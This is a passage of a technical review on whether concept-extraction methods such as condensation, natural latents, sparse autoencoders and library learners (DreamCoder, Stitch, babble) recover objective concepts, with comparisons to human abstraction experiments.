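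A description stores this information in pieces, and each piece has a scope, which is the set of words it is about. The pieces whose scope includes a given word must together be enough to reconstruct that word. Answering a question about a set of words requires reading every piece whose scope includes at least one of them. The table shows how many bits must be read to answer such questions for Kirchner's three descriptions and for one that stores the whole text as a single block.

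| Description | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with scope 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Whole text in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic with scope 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single block and the description with the topic at its full scope both store four bits, so they tie on total length. The second is better under condensation, because answering a question about even one word requires reading all four bits of the block. Demski (2026) writes in *Condensation and relevance* that compression "mashes all the information together", while condensation sorts it. In the full theory, pieces with wide scopes can also shorten the pieces beneath them, because anyone who reads a narrow piece also reads the wider ones.

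A description is perfect if every question takes the fewest possible bits to answer, which is the entropy of the words asked about. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) restates Eisenstat's conditions for this. Each observable within a piece's scope must determine the piece on its own, as "cat" determines the topic. Each piece must also be independent of everything except the pieces nested beneath it, once we know the pieces whose wider scopes contain its own.

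Eisenstat's objectivity theorem compares two descriptions of the same observables. In each description, a scope's bundle is the piece stored at that scope together with all the pieces stored at wider scopes that contain it. If both descriptions are perfect, each scope's bundle in one determines the same scope's bundle in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case in which only one piece is shared.

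The theorem allows two perfect descriptions to differ in their individual pieces. In the three-word texts, one description might record whether the first word belongs to the group "cat or hammer" or to "dog or saw", while another might use the groups "cat or saw" and "dog or hammer". Either record identifies the word once the topic is known. The two descriptions must agree on the topic, and on the topic and the first word's record taken together, but their groupings are different concepts.

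When scores are imperfect, information can end up in pieces with neighbouring scopes. The general theorem then limits how uncertain a bundle in one description can be once a somewhat larger bundle in the other is known. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, illustrates this weaker kind of agreement with a random walk, a position that moves one step up or down at each moment. A description of the walk can record its position at some intermediate time, then at a time within each of the two resulting intervals, and so on. Two descriptions that divide the intervals at different times do not match piece by piece, but a few positions from one should approximately determine each position in the other.

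Eisenstat says it is still unclear how widely the theorem applies. One example that meets a strict set of conditions has many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. The biases can serve as the shared variables if each die contributes to enough observations. The theorem is harder to apply to ordinary scenes. A description of a picture might have one variable for a tree's position and others for the shapes of its branches, but the theorem works best when large and small features differ greatly in scale. Eisenstat suspects that many natural distributions, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not meet the strict conditions.

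### The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

In a disentangled representation, each component is supposed to track one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot single out such a representation. Any two or more independent factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays the same.

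Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then the mixtures

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. A process that makes images from size and brightness could start from the mixtures instead, undo the mixing, and produce exactly the same images with the same probabilities. No method that sees only the images can tell which pair they came from. The normal distribution makes this easy because rotating it changes nothing, but the theorem also covers distributions without that symmetry, through more complicated transformations.

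Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with known factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Useful methods may still exist, since real data can have structure that matches an extractor's assumptions. But the theorem implies that the extracted concepts depend partly on those assumptions, and that the assumptions must fit the data.

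This is consistent with natural latents. If two photographs each reveal both the size and the brightness of an object, the pair "size and brightness" can be a natural latent, and so can the pair of mixtures. The translation theorem guarantees only that each pair determines the other. Condensation combines variables with the same scope into one piece, so it would separate size from brightness only if some observables depended on one and not the other. Both theories can therefore show what information two descriptions share without showing how to divide it into variables.

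Extra information can help with the division. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses data from several classes. If the classes change the distribution of the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways, and some further assumptions hold, the variables that depend on the class are unique except for their order and a separate, possibly non-linear rescaling of each. The researcher has to know which class each observation came from, which is a form of supervision.

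### Assumptions as a class of allowed concepts

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, formalize an extractor's assumptions. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate a network's activations. The assumptions specify which distributions the concepts may have and how the concepts may produce activations.

In one of their examples, an activation takes two values, u and v, equally often. In the first model, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v otherwise, while concept b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. In the second model, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. Both models produce u half the time, but v is equally likely to mean a or b in the first model and always means d in the second.

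A researcher who assumes that concepts and activations correspond one to one has to choose the second model, while one who assumes the noisy relation between them has to choose the first. The data and assumptions can therefore leave only one explanation, a property called identifiability, even when the choice of that explanation is due entirely to the extractor.

The main theorem gives a way to calculate how much freedom a set of assumptions leaves in choosing the concepts. Some transformations of the concepts keep their distribution in the allowed class, and some keep the way the concepts produce activations in the allowed class. Under some technical conditions, two models with the same activations can differ only by a transformation that does both. If the only such transformations rename or rescale the concepts, then the assumptions determine the concepts except for their names and scales.

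Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, illustrates how assumptions narrow the set of possible concepts. Suppose each activation is a linear combination of the concepts. Then any invertible linear transformation of the concepts fits the activations equally well. Requiring the concepts to be independent, with variance 1, still allows rotations, including the one that mixed size and brightness. If at most one concept has a normal distribution, rotations are ruled out too, and only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined. Locatello and colleagues' theorem still applies to concepts that aren't normally distributed because it allows non-linear transformations, which the linear assumption excludes.

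The same analysis applies to sparse autoencoders, which are among the most widely used concept extractors. They represent each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Suppose at most s directions are active at once, and every combination of s directions can occur at varying strengths. Then the directions are unique up to order and scale if every set of 2s of them is linearly independent. If two different sums gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out.

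Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this independence condition, although researchers can check for it afterwards. Squires and Ravikumar cite studies in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learned different features. They also leave open what happens when no model in the class fits the activations exactly, which is probably the usual case. A uniqueness theorem is then little evidence that the concepts come from the network, because an extractor may find the best sparse description of activations that the network does not organise sparsely.

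### Choosing the observables

Natural latents and condensation both start from an agreed division of the world into observables, and a different division can change which concepts are shared. The three-word texts contain four independent bits, one for the topic and three for the word choices. If the observables are these four bits instead of the words, the topic is itself an observable. The four observables share nothing, and a perfect description of the same texts stores each bit separately.

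How the data are divided into observables also affects the size of the errors. In the bag with two types of coin, a batch of 1,000 tosses reveals the type with near certainty, but a single toss only reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.92. If each toss is a separate observable, the type of coin still makes the tosses independent but does not meet the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also grows with the number of observables. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they recommend treating the first and second 500 as two observables, which should give a much tighter bound than treating each roll as a separate observable. This is sensible when the aim is to show that a shared variable exists, but which variables qualify then depends partly on how the analyst groups the data.

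For language, Kirchner used positions in a text as the observables. In random 12-token windows from the open web, no method found concepts that improved much on storing every token separately. Kirchner attributes this to dividing the text by position, since a topic or a phrase can begin anywhere in a random window, and suggests that grammatical units might work better. An extractor based on phrases and one based on positions could therefore produce different concepts, even if each scored well by its own measure.

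### Testing the conditions on networks

To apply the theorems to a trained network, we need evidence that its internal variables meet the conditions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives one set of conditions under which a language model's activations are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts given the text. The text must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts, and the possible next tokens must be diverse enough. The derivation also assumes that such concepts generated the text, so it can't be used to show that they did.

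Kirchner tried the condensation score on real networks. A linear probe could read the topic with perfect accuracy from a small transformer trained on the three-word texts, but the topic's scope depended on how Kirchner measured it. The topic is correlated with all three words, and a scope of all three gets the perfect score. Deleting the topic from the activations worsens the predictions of only the second and third words, because the network predicts the first word before it receives any of the text. This narrower scope gets a worse score. Correlation reflects the structure of the data, while deletion shows how the network uses the concept, so the better-scoring description seems less relevant to a researcher who wants the agent's ontology.

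Kirchner also compared sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and with random directions. On artificial data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, using activations from a small transformer and from GPT-2 small.

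The ranking changed on a task where GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The concept to find was which of 50 words had come first. Each of the autoencoder's best features picked out a single word, such as "gym", and so was informative about only 2 per cent of the texts. Principal component analysis used coarser distinctions that together carried more information, and it scored clearly better. Kirchner concludes that the score measures whether an extractor's assumptions match the form of the concepts shared across the data. These experiments do not test the agreement theorem, since Kirchner did not check whether two descriptions with good scores contain the same concepts.

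### Convergence between networks

Separate evidence comes from comparing networks with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and another text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as evidence that different systems arrive at shared concepts in practice.

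In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested the claim on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' overall patterns of similarity among all the inputs. Another counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other.

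Unrelated representations can get a high CKA score if they have many dimensions and there are few inputs. For the neighbour measure, the expected overlap by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, however wide the networks are. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems with a null test. They shuffled which text went with which image, repeated the calculation, including the search over layers, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

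The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

This conclusion may be too strong about the overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. The agreement about neighbours is better supported.

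It is less clear what that agreement means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never say precisely what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which different networks learn a similar statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On that reading, convergence is good evidence that the data constrain what networks learn, and it would help explain why a concept found in one network might be useful for studying another.

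Agreement between networks still does not determine which concepts an extractor should return. Both of Gröger and colleagues' measures ignore rotations of the activations, so two networks can match perfectly without showing whether the right variables are size and brightness or mixtures of the two. Extractors need further assumptions to choose between these options. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that dictionary-learning methods assume the concepts are sparse, while methods for aligning representations typically assume only that the representations are the same apart from changes such as rotation and scale.

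An extractor can also make the same mistake on every network. Suppose many networks all represent which of 50 possible words comes first as a single variable with 50 values. A sparse autoencoder could split that variable into 50 yes-or-no features in each network. The lists of features might then match across networks, even though no network contains those 50 separate concepts.

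## Library-learning programs compared on the same tasks

If two library learners receive the same programs and return different libraries, the difference must come from the learners, since there is no network or person under study. Researchers have run DreamCoder, Stitch and babble on many of the same programs. All three try to minimise the combined length of the library and the programs rewritten with it, but they consider different rewritings and search differently.

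### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) present in *DreamCoder*, repeats a cycle of three phases:

- Wake: DreamCoder tries to solve a set of tasks, most of them given as a few examples of inputs and outputs. It tries programs in order of probability, as estimated by a neural network that reads the examples, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
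- Abstraction: It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments they share, and adds the one that shortens the library and programs most. It stops when no further fragment helps.
- Dreaming: It assembles random programs from the library, uses them to make practice tasks, and trains the neural network on these and on the real tasks in equal parts.

The rewriting lets DreamCoder find functions that no solution contains explicitly. For example, one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number, each with its own recursion that contains the arithmetic. About 10¹⁴ rewritings are possible, and in one of them both solutions take the form "apply this operation to every item". DreamCoder turns that form into a function, which programmers call map.

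In the list domain, DreamCoder's later functions build on its earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then its nth largest item, and finally to sort by taking the nth largest item for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with the original primitives. It is neither insertion sort nor merge sort, and its "nth largest" step comes from the library DreamCoder built while solving other tasks.

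The search also affects the library. When Ellis and colleagues removed the neural network but kept the same primitives, tasks and measure of length, the final libraries had fewer layers of functions built on other learned functions.

### Stitch against DreamCoder

Stitch skips the rewriting and searches directly for the fragment that saves the most. It starts with an empty placeholder and fills it in one piece at a time, keeping track of where the unfinished fragment still matches. In the three small arithmetic programs discussed earlier, the unfinished fragment 3 + ? matches in four places, which contain 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols, or 24 in total. No completion of this fragment can save more than 24 symbols, so if Stitch has already found a fragment that saves 25, it can drop this one and all its completions. The search continues until no unfinished fragment could beat the best one found.

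Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder on programs from earlier DreamCoder runs. At each step, they gave Stitch the same programs DreamCoder had been given and had it learn the same number of functions. The tasks came from five domains: lists (108 tasks), text editing (128), line drawings in the Logo language (80), block towers (56) and physics equations (60). On text, Logo, towers and physics, Stitch always compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder, and often considerably better. On lists it usually did better but sometimes did worse, because it has trouble learning functions that take other functions as inputs, such as map.

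The scoring probably favoured Stitch a little. Bowers and colleagues gave every function the same probability when measuring length, while DreamCoder had chosen its libraries using learned probabilities suited to its own search. The difference in speed is too large for this to matter, since Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Stitch also used less than a hundredth of the memory.

A learner's speed can determine whether it returns any concepts. On larger collections of 250 programs each, DreamCoder found no functions even after hours with 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions per collection, which made unseen programs from the same domains 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. DreamCoder's failure was therefore not evidence that the programs lacked shared parts.

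### Adding equations

Stitch guarantees the best single fragment at each step, but it does not support equations, as *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) notes. babble, which Cao, Kunkel and colleagues introduce in *BABBLE* (2022), lets the user supply equations that declare different-looking programs equal.

The expressions 2 + 1, 3 + 1, 1 + 4 and 1 + 5 contain 12 symbols in total. Without equations, a function "x + 1" fits only the first two. Its definition takes three symbols and each use saves one, so the total would rise to 13 and the learner rejects it. Given the equation x + y = y + x, babble first builds a compact store of all the equivalent forms, including 4 + 1 and 5 + 1. It then compares pairs of expressions from the top down, keeping the parts that match and putting a placeholder where they differ. Comparing 2 + 1 with 4 + 1 gives "x + 1", which now fits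 all four expressions and reduces the total to 11 symbols. The library therefore contains the concept "add one" only if babble is given the equation.

An equation can also change which abstraction babble learns. Cao and colleagues use three drawings made of regular polygons, some enlarged and some at standard size. Without equations, the best function draws a standard-size polygon with a given number of sides, and each enlargement is a separate step outside the function. The library and drawings then take a total of 81 symbols. With the equation "a figure equals itself scaled by 1", babble can treat the standard-size polygons as scaled ones too. It learns a function that takes both the number of sides and the size, and the total falls to 72.

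The same thing happened with full collections of technical drawings. The table gives their sizes in symbols before compression and after, including the library.

| Drawings | Before | Without equations | With equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Nuts and bolts, redundant steps removed | 18,259 | 2,215 | 1,744 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
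| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |

The original nuts-and-bolts programs contained redundant steps, such as scaling a figure by 1. Removing these steps shortened the input but lengthened the compressed output when the learner had no equations, because the steps had helped it line up the polygons. With equations, the compressed size was the same either way. Cao and colleagues suspect the steps were left over from a program that generated the drawings from human-designed parts such as "scaled polygon". If so, the dataset still contained traces of the concept the learner found in it.

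babble also compressed the programs from DreamCoder's five domains better than DreamCoder did, and 10 to 100 times faster. It did so on lists and physics even with the equations switched off, so the equations account for only part of its advantage.

Equations make a library less sensitive to how someone wrote the programs, but the researcher has to choose the equations. They can also remove distinctions that matter for interpretability. Under the usual equations of logic, the either-but-not-both and one-alone formulas for XOR are equal, although they describe networks with different hidden units.

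### Starting from a few Lisp primitives

DreamCoder normally starts with useful functions such as map in its library. Ellis and colleagues also ran it with only a small subset of the primitives of the 1959 programming language Lisp, such as taking the first item of a list, taking the rest, and joining an item onto the front. They added one primitive that lets a program call itself. The tasks were 20 exercises typical of introductory programming classes.

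DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks. It first learned fold, which combines the items in a list into one result, and then unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. From these it built map, filter, the length of a list, and zip, which combines two lists item by item. Functional programmers already knew that the others could be built from fold and unfold. The run took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time.

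A second run started with map, fold and arithmetic, and learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. While learning these, it built vector operations and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

These runs show that a learner can reach familiar concepts from a small starting set of primitives, but not that it would reach the same ones from a different set, because the two runs also had different tasks. The Lisp primitives already treat a list as a first item followed by the rest, and fold and unfold follow that structure. With a language that numbered the positions in a list, the learner might well have come up with loops through those positions instead. Ellis and colleagues recommend building in general-purpose functions because learning everything from scratch takes so much computation.

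The functions DreamCoder found also depended on how far it could rewrite its solutions. Bowers and colleagues took programs that DreamCoder had written for functional-programming exercises, gave them to several learners, and checked which of five standard functions each learner recovered. The Stitch rows refer to a slower prototype that could use parts of DreamCoder.

| Learner | Functions found | Time |
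|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, 1 rewriting step | map, zip | 67 seconds |
| DreamCoder, 2 steps | map, filter | 116 seconds |
| DreamCoder, 3 steps | map, filter, zip | 38 minutes |
| DreamCoder, 4 steps | all five | 63 hours |
| Stitch | fold, map, zip | 8 minutes |
| Stitch with DreamCoder's probabilities | fold, map, zip | 14 minutes |
| Stitch with 1 rewriting step | fold, unfold, map, zip | 54 minutes |
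| Stitch with both | all five | 51 minutes |

A researcher who stopped DreamCoder at three steps would have concluded that fold and unfold were not shared concepts. With two steps, DreamCoder found filter instead of zip. The Stitch prototype with rewriting found filter only when it ranked the candidates by DreamCoder's probabilities.

### Guidance from language

Wong and colleagues used the polygon example described earlier to argue that compression can reject the more general function, but they did not measure how often this happens. Their remedy, LAPS, adds descriptions such as "large six gon" to the training tasks. It estimates how likely each word is to appear in a task's description when a particular function appears in the solution, and favours libraries whose functions correspond closely to particular words. This favours a general polygon function because "gon" appears in the descriptions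 of polygons of every size.

To compare the libraries, Wong and colleagues removed the descriptions and the neural network and enumerated programs for new tasks. DreamCoder's best library solved 27.2 per cent of string-editing tasks, and the best LAPS library solved 33.2 per cent. The figures were 41.4 and 62.2 per cent for drawing tasks, and 53.6 and 93.0 per cent for questions about scenes.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the preference for functions that match words. LAPS also used the descriptions to search for solutions during training, so it solved more tasks and had more programs to compress. When Wong and colleagues added the preference to a version that already used language in its search, the best result on drawings rose from 86.5 to 98.2 per cent, but the result on strings fell from 57.0 to 54.6.

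Most of the descriptions were also synthetic. Templates generated them from the objects and relations in each task, so they used the researchers' categories consistently. LAPS solved 89.2 per cent of drawing tasks after training on template descriptions, but 58.6 per cent after training on human-written ones. People wrote the test descriptions in both cases. Language guidance therefore adds another prior, which favours concepts with names. This may be useful for writing readable programs, but a network's concepts need not have names.

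A later system, LILO, gives language a larger role. According to *VeriBase* (2026), it uses a language model to help write the programs, compresses them with Stitch and then documents the resulting functions automatically. The extractor therefore produces the descriptions that readers see as well as the functions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues compare learned libraries with people's own helper functions to study whether people would choose the same functions.

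### The claim to have rediscovered Schank's primitives

The format of the input limits what a library can contain. *Twitch* (2026) applied Stitch to proofs about equations and rarely obtained functions that take other functions as inputs, because the terms in the proofs had no such structure. The same issue affects a more ambitious claim by Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*

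In 1972 Roger Schank proposed that people understand events in terms of about 11 primitive actions, including the transfer of possession (ATRANS), physical movement (PTRANS) and the transfer of information (MTRANS). Balogh adapted DreamCoder's cycle to events and reported that compression alone recovers several of these primitives, along with others that Schank missed.

The method represents an event as a change in a set of facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value. If John gives Mary a book, "John has book" disappears and "Mary has book" appears. The learner starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove one, move one between entities, or change a value. When an operator often occurs with a particular relation, the learner proposes a version specialised for that relation. For example, it combines "move" with "has" to create MOVE_PROP_has, which Balogh identifies with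 ATRANS. The learner can also join operators that often occur together, but it can't invent a relation, so every specialised operator combines one of the four general ones with a relation already in the data.

Balogh's first dataset contained synthetic events generated from templates for Schank's own categories, such as "give" and "sell" for ATRANS. Recovering those categories shows that the algorithm works, and Balogh presents the result mainly as such a check. Balogh says that perhaps the most interesting result is that giving information differs from giving an object because the giver keeps the information. The templates also built in this difference through the way they changed the facts.

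The more important test used 2,000 events from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events that crowdworkers annotated under fixed headings. Balogh assigned a relation to each heading by hand, and the most common operators follow that assignment closely.

| What the ATOMIC field records | Relation assigned | Operator found | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone wants next | wants | CHANGE_wants | 405 |
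| How someone feels | feels | CHANGE_feels | 357 |
| How others would describe the person | is | CHANGE_is | 355 |
| What the person needed beforehand | needs | CHANGE_needs | 193 |
| Why the person did it | intends | CHANGE_intends | 132 |

These five operators account for 72 per cent of all uses. The uses of all the operators add up to exactly 2,000, so each event took a single operator, and the ranking mostly reflects how often each relation appeared in the sample. The match is even closer on a second collection, GLUCOSE, where the operators had exactly the same shares as the corresponding labels from Balogh's conversion. Those labels were 55.8 per cent status, 20.2 possession, 11.4 emotion, 7.6 location and 3.4 knowledge.

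Balogh anticipates the objection that this only groups events by relation, and replies that an operator survives only if it saves more bits than it adds. But in Balogh's worked example, a specialised operator reaches that point after five uses, so with 2,000 events the test mainly removes rare relations. It would also keep an operator for changes in the day of the week if enough events recorded such a change. The three main Schank-like operators appeared every time Balogh varied the starting operators, the frequency threshold, the search width and the number of events, but none of these variations changed the relations.

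The last piece of evidence is transfer between the two collections. The library learned from GLUCOSE describes every ATOMIC event at an average of 35.7 bits, against 35.0 for the library learned from ATOMIC itself. Balogh takes this small difference as a sign that the operators are universal, but the four starting operators also cover every event at 35.7 bits, so the GLUCOSE library gave no measurable benefit on ATOMIC. The ATOMIC library gave a small benefit on GLUCOSE, needing 33.1 bits per event, compared with 33.6 for the starting operators and 32.2 for GLUCOSE's own library. Some overlap was likely anyway, because Balogh had converted both collections into facts with shared relations such as "has", "feels" and "knows". A test of whether the operators are universal would need events encoded without separate relations for wanting, feeling and having, so that the learner had to find those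 distinctions itself.

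## Studies of people, whose own abstractions can be observed

A compression model's library is easier to check when the agent has shown which abstractions it uses. People show theirs when they describe a pattern in words, or save part of their work and build new things from it. Experimenters can record these descriptions and saved parts and compare them with the library that a model learns from the same tasks.

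Descriptions in words can be ambiguous. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) taught some people the concept "the unique tallest" and others "one of the tallest", which allows ties. People in both groups wrote that they had learned "tallest".

### Short descriptions and short programs

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) compared people's descriptions of tile patterns with DreamCoder's programs. To collect patterns that people regard as simple, they showed each participant a four-by-four board of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. The researchers kept the 500 most common boards, and other people described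 each one in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it.

DreamCoder then wrote programs for the same boards in a language for moving, turning, lifting and lowering a pen. When it could add functions to its library, boards with short descriptions tended to have short programs. Without a library the correlation was not significant, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). The two vocabularies clearly overlapped in one case, where a participant wrote "U shape" and the program called a learned function that draws a U.

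Matching lengths is weaker evidence than matching concepts. Two vocabularies can both give short descriptions of regular boards and long descriptions of irregular ones, even if they divide the boards into different parts. The pen language also makes lines and corners short to write, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with another language. They say that having to define a new base language for each domain is an important limitation.

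They also trained a neural network to uncover the red tiles on hidden boards while avoiding the white ones. Although it trained on boards from people, the network did better on boards that another network had generated to have similar statistics, whereas people did better on the boards from people. The network also did better on the boards from people when it was additionally trained to predict a numerical summary of each board from DreamCoder with a library. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of board when it predicted summaries from DreamCoder without a library (p = 0.11) or predicted the board itself. The library's learned functions therefore seem to capture some of what people find simple, although the summaries came from the neural network that guides DreamCoder's search, not from the programs themselves.

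### The Pattern Builder task

Saved work allows a more direct comparison. In the Pattern Builder task, which Hernandez Cano and colleagues used to study people's libraries, participants recreate target patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. They start with six patterns: a blank grid, a horizontal line, a vertical line, a diagonal, the outline of a square and a filled triangle. They can combine two patterns by adding them, subtracting one from the other or keeping their overlap. They can also change a single pattern by inverting it or by reflecting it horizontally, vertically or along the diagonal. Participants can save the result of any step as a "helper", which remains available in later tasks unless they delete it.

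For example, a participant can build a thick cross from a horizontal line. Adding the line to its reflection, which lies in the next row, gives a line two cells thick. Reflecting this thick line across the diagonal gives a vertical one, and adding the two gives the cross. The participant might save the cross, the thick line, both or neither.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues ran two experiments, and count 30 participants in each, although an appendix gives 26 and 25 after exclusions. The experiments differed in how their targets were related:

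- Experiment 1 had 14 targets, most of which modify an earlier target. The second target adds a square to the first, for example, and the third inverts the second. Saving finished targets works well here.
- Experiment 2 had 16 targets in four groups of four. The targets in a group all come from one hidden part and a basic shape. One adds the shape to the part, one subtracts it, one keeps the overlap, and one inverts the part before adding the shape. No target could be built from another in its group more briefly than from the hidden part, so it pays to save that part.

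The design separates two ways of choosing helpers. Retrospective compression chooses the helpers that most shorten the programs for tasks solved so far. Prospective compression chooses those expected to shorten programs most over the whole sequence, including tasks still to come. Suppose the first target in a group is an X plus a square. The X takes four symbols (add, diagonal, reflect, diagonal) and the whole target takes six. If a helper's score is its size times the number of programs that contain it, the target scores 6 and the X scores 4, so retrospective compression prefers the target. The X overtakes the target only when a second task uses the X, which raises its score to 8. Someone who expected more patterns built on the X would save it straight away.

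The researchers compared people with six models.

| Model | What it saves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | Ran out of computation at task 7 in Experiment 1 and task 9 in Experiment 2 |
| Greedy | The finished pattern | Completed Experiment 1, failed from task 9 in Experiment 2 |
| Random | Each step of its solution, with a fixed probability | Failed the last four tasks of Experiment 1 |
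| Retrospective compression | The steps that best compress its solutions so far | Completed both |
| Language model | Functions it writes while solving the task | Completed both |
| Language model with history | The same, but it also sees the earlier tasks | Completed both |

Both language-model versions used GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, with up to five attempts per target. They represent general preferences about which shapes are worth naming, without using an explicit compression rule. The retrospective model saved as many helpers per task as people did on average.

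People built 92.4 per cent of the targets correctly in Experiment 1 and 81.9 per cent in Experiment 2. They added an average of 1.16 helpers per task in the first experiment and 1.30 in the second. With these helpers they took 3.9 and 4.5 steps per target, while programs without helpers took 8.6 and 9.6. The programs without helpers grew longer over each experiment, but the number of steps people took stayed roughly level.

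Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared the libraries by taking the helpers that people saved most often and measuring how much these would compress the programs for the entire sequence. They did the same for the three models that had completed both experiments. As an upper reference, they used helpers chosen with knowledge of every task. In Experiment 1, people and retrospective compression both came close to this reference. In Experiment 2, people were again close to it and scored above retrospective compression. People scored above both language-model versions in both experiments. The researchers show the scores in a graph but give only their order in the text, and they report no statistical test of the differences.

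### Why compressing past tasks gave the wrong helpers

In Experiment 2, the retrospective model's library could solve every task but did not accurately describe people's concepts. In Experiment 1, it was a good match, because saving finished targets helped with both past and future tasks. Whether a compression model appears to recover people's abstractions can therefore depend on which tasks the experimenter chose.

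Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people compress prospectively. Their results fit this, but they did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so their support for the prospective account is only that the alternatives did worse. The comparison may also have favoured people in two ways. The retrospective model chose among the steps of its own solutions, which may have differed from the steps people took. The human library, unlike the model's, pooled the most popular choices of a whole group, which removes individual mistakes and could make it better than most participants' own libraries. Running retrospective compression on each participant's recorded steps, then comparing the result with what that person saved, would address both problems.

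*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be Experiment 1. People's libraries ranged from no helpers to 35. In the first seven tasks, between 53 and 64 per cent of those who saved anything chose the task's most popular helper, compared with between 81 and 94 per cent in four of the later tasks. Over the same period, the share who saved the finished target rose from 50.8 to 78.5 per cent. Much of the agreement probably came from the tasks rather than from people converging on shared concepts, because Experiment 1 rewarded saving finished targets.

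Zhao and colleagues also found that the number of candidates a search with a growing library had to examine was a good predictor of how long people spent on a pattern (r = 0.82), while the length of the shortest program was not a reliable one. An extractor that ranks explanations only by length would miss this effect of search.

A person's library can also depend on the order in which they see the evidence. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores and reuses parts of earlier solutions. The model predicts that the same evidence in a different order will lead to different concepts. The two Pattern Builder experiments can't test this directly, because they differed in their targets as well as in the order.

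### Estimating the primitives from learning curves

In the studies of boards and patterns, the experimenters chose the starting language. Piantadosi and colleagues instead treated the primitives as unknown and estimated them from how people learn. In the OR/XOR example, the researcher's choice of primitives determined which function counted as simple. If people learn simple concepts faster, then how fast they learn each function is evidence about which primitives they use.

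Piantadosi and colleagues recruited 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Across the experiment, the word had 108 meanings, from "circle" to "exactly one other object is the same colour". Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size, and judged which objects were wudsy. The right answers appeared after each set and stayed on the screen.

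Each candidate set of primitives defines a learning model. The model starts with a prior that generally favours rules with fewer primitives, and updates it on the labelled objects, giving recent ones more weight and allowing for some noise. It predicts that the share of people who call an object wudsy will equal the total probability of the rules that include that object.

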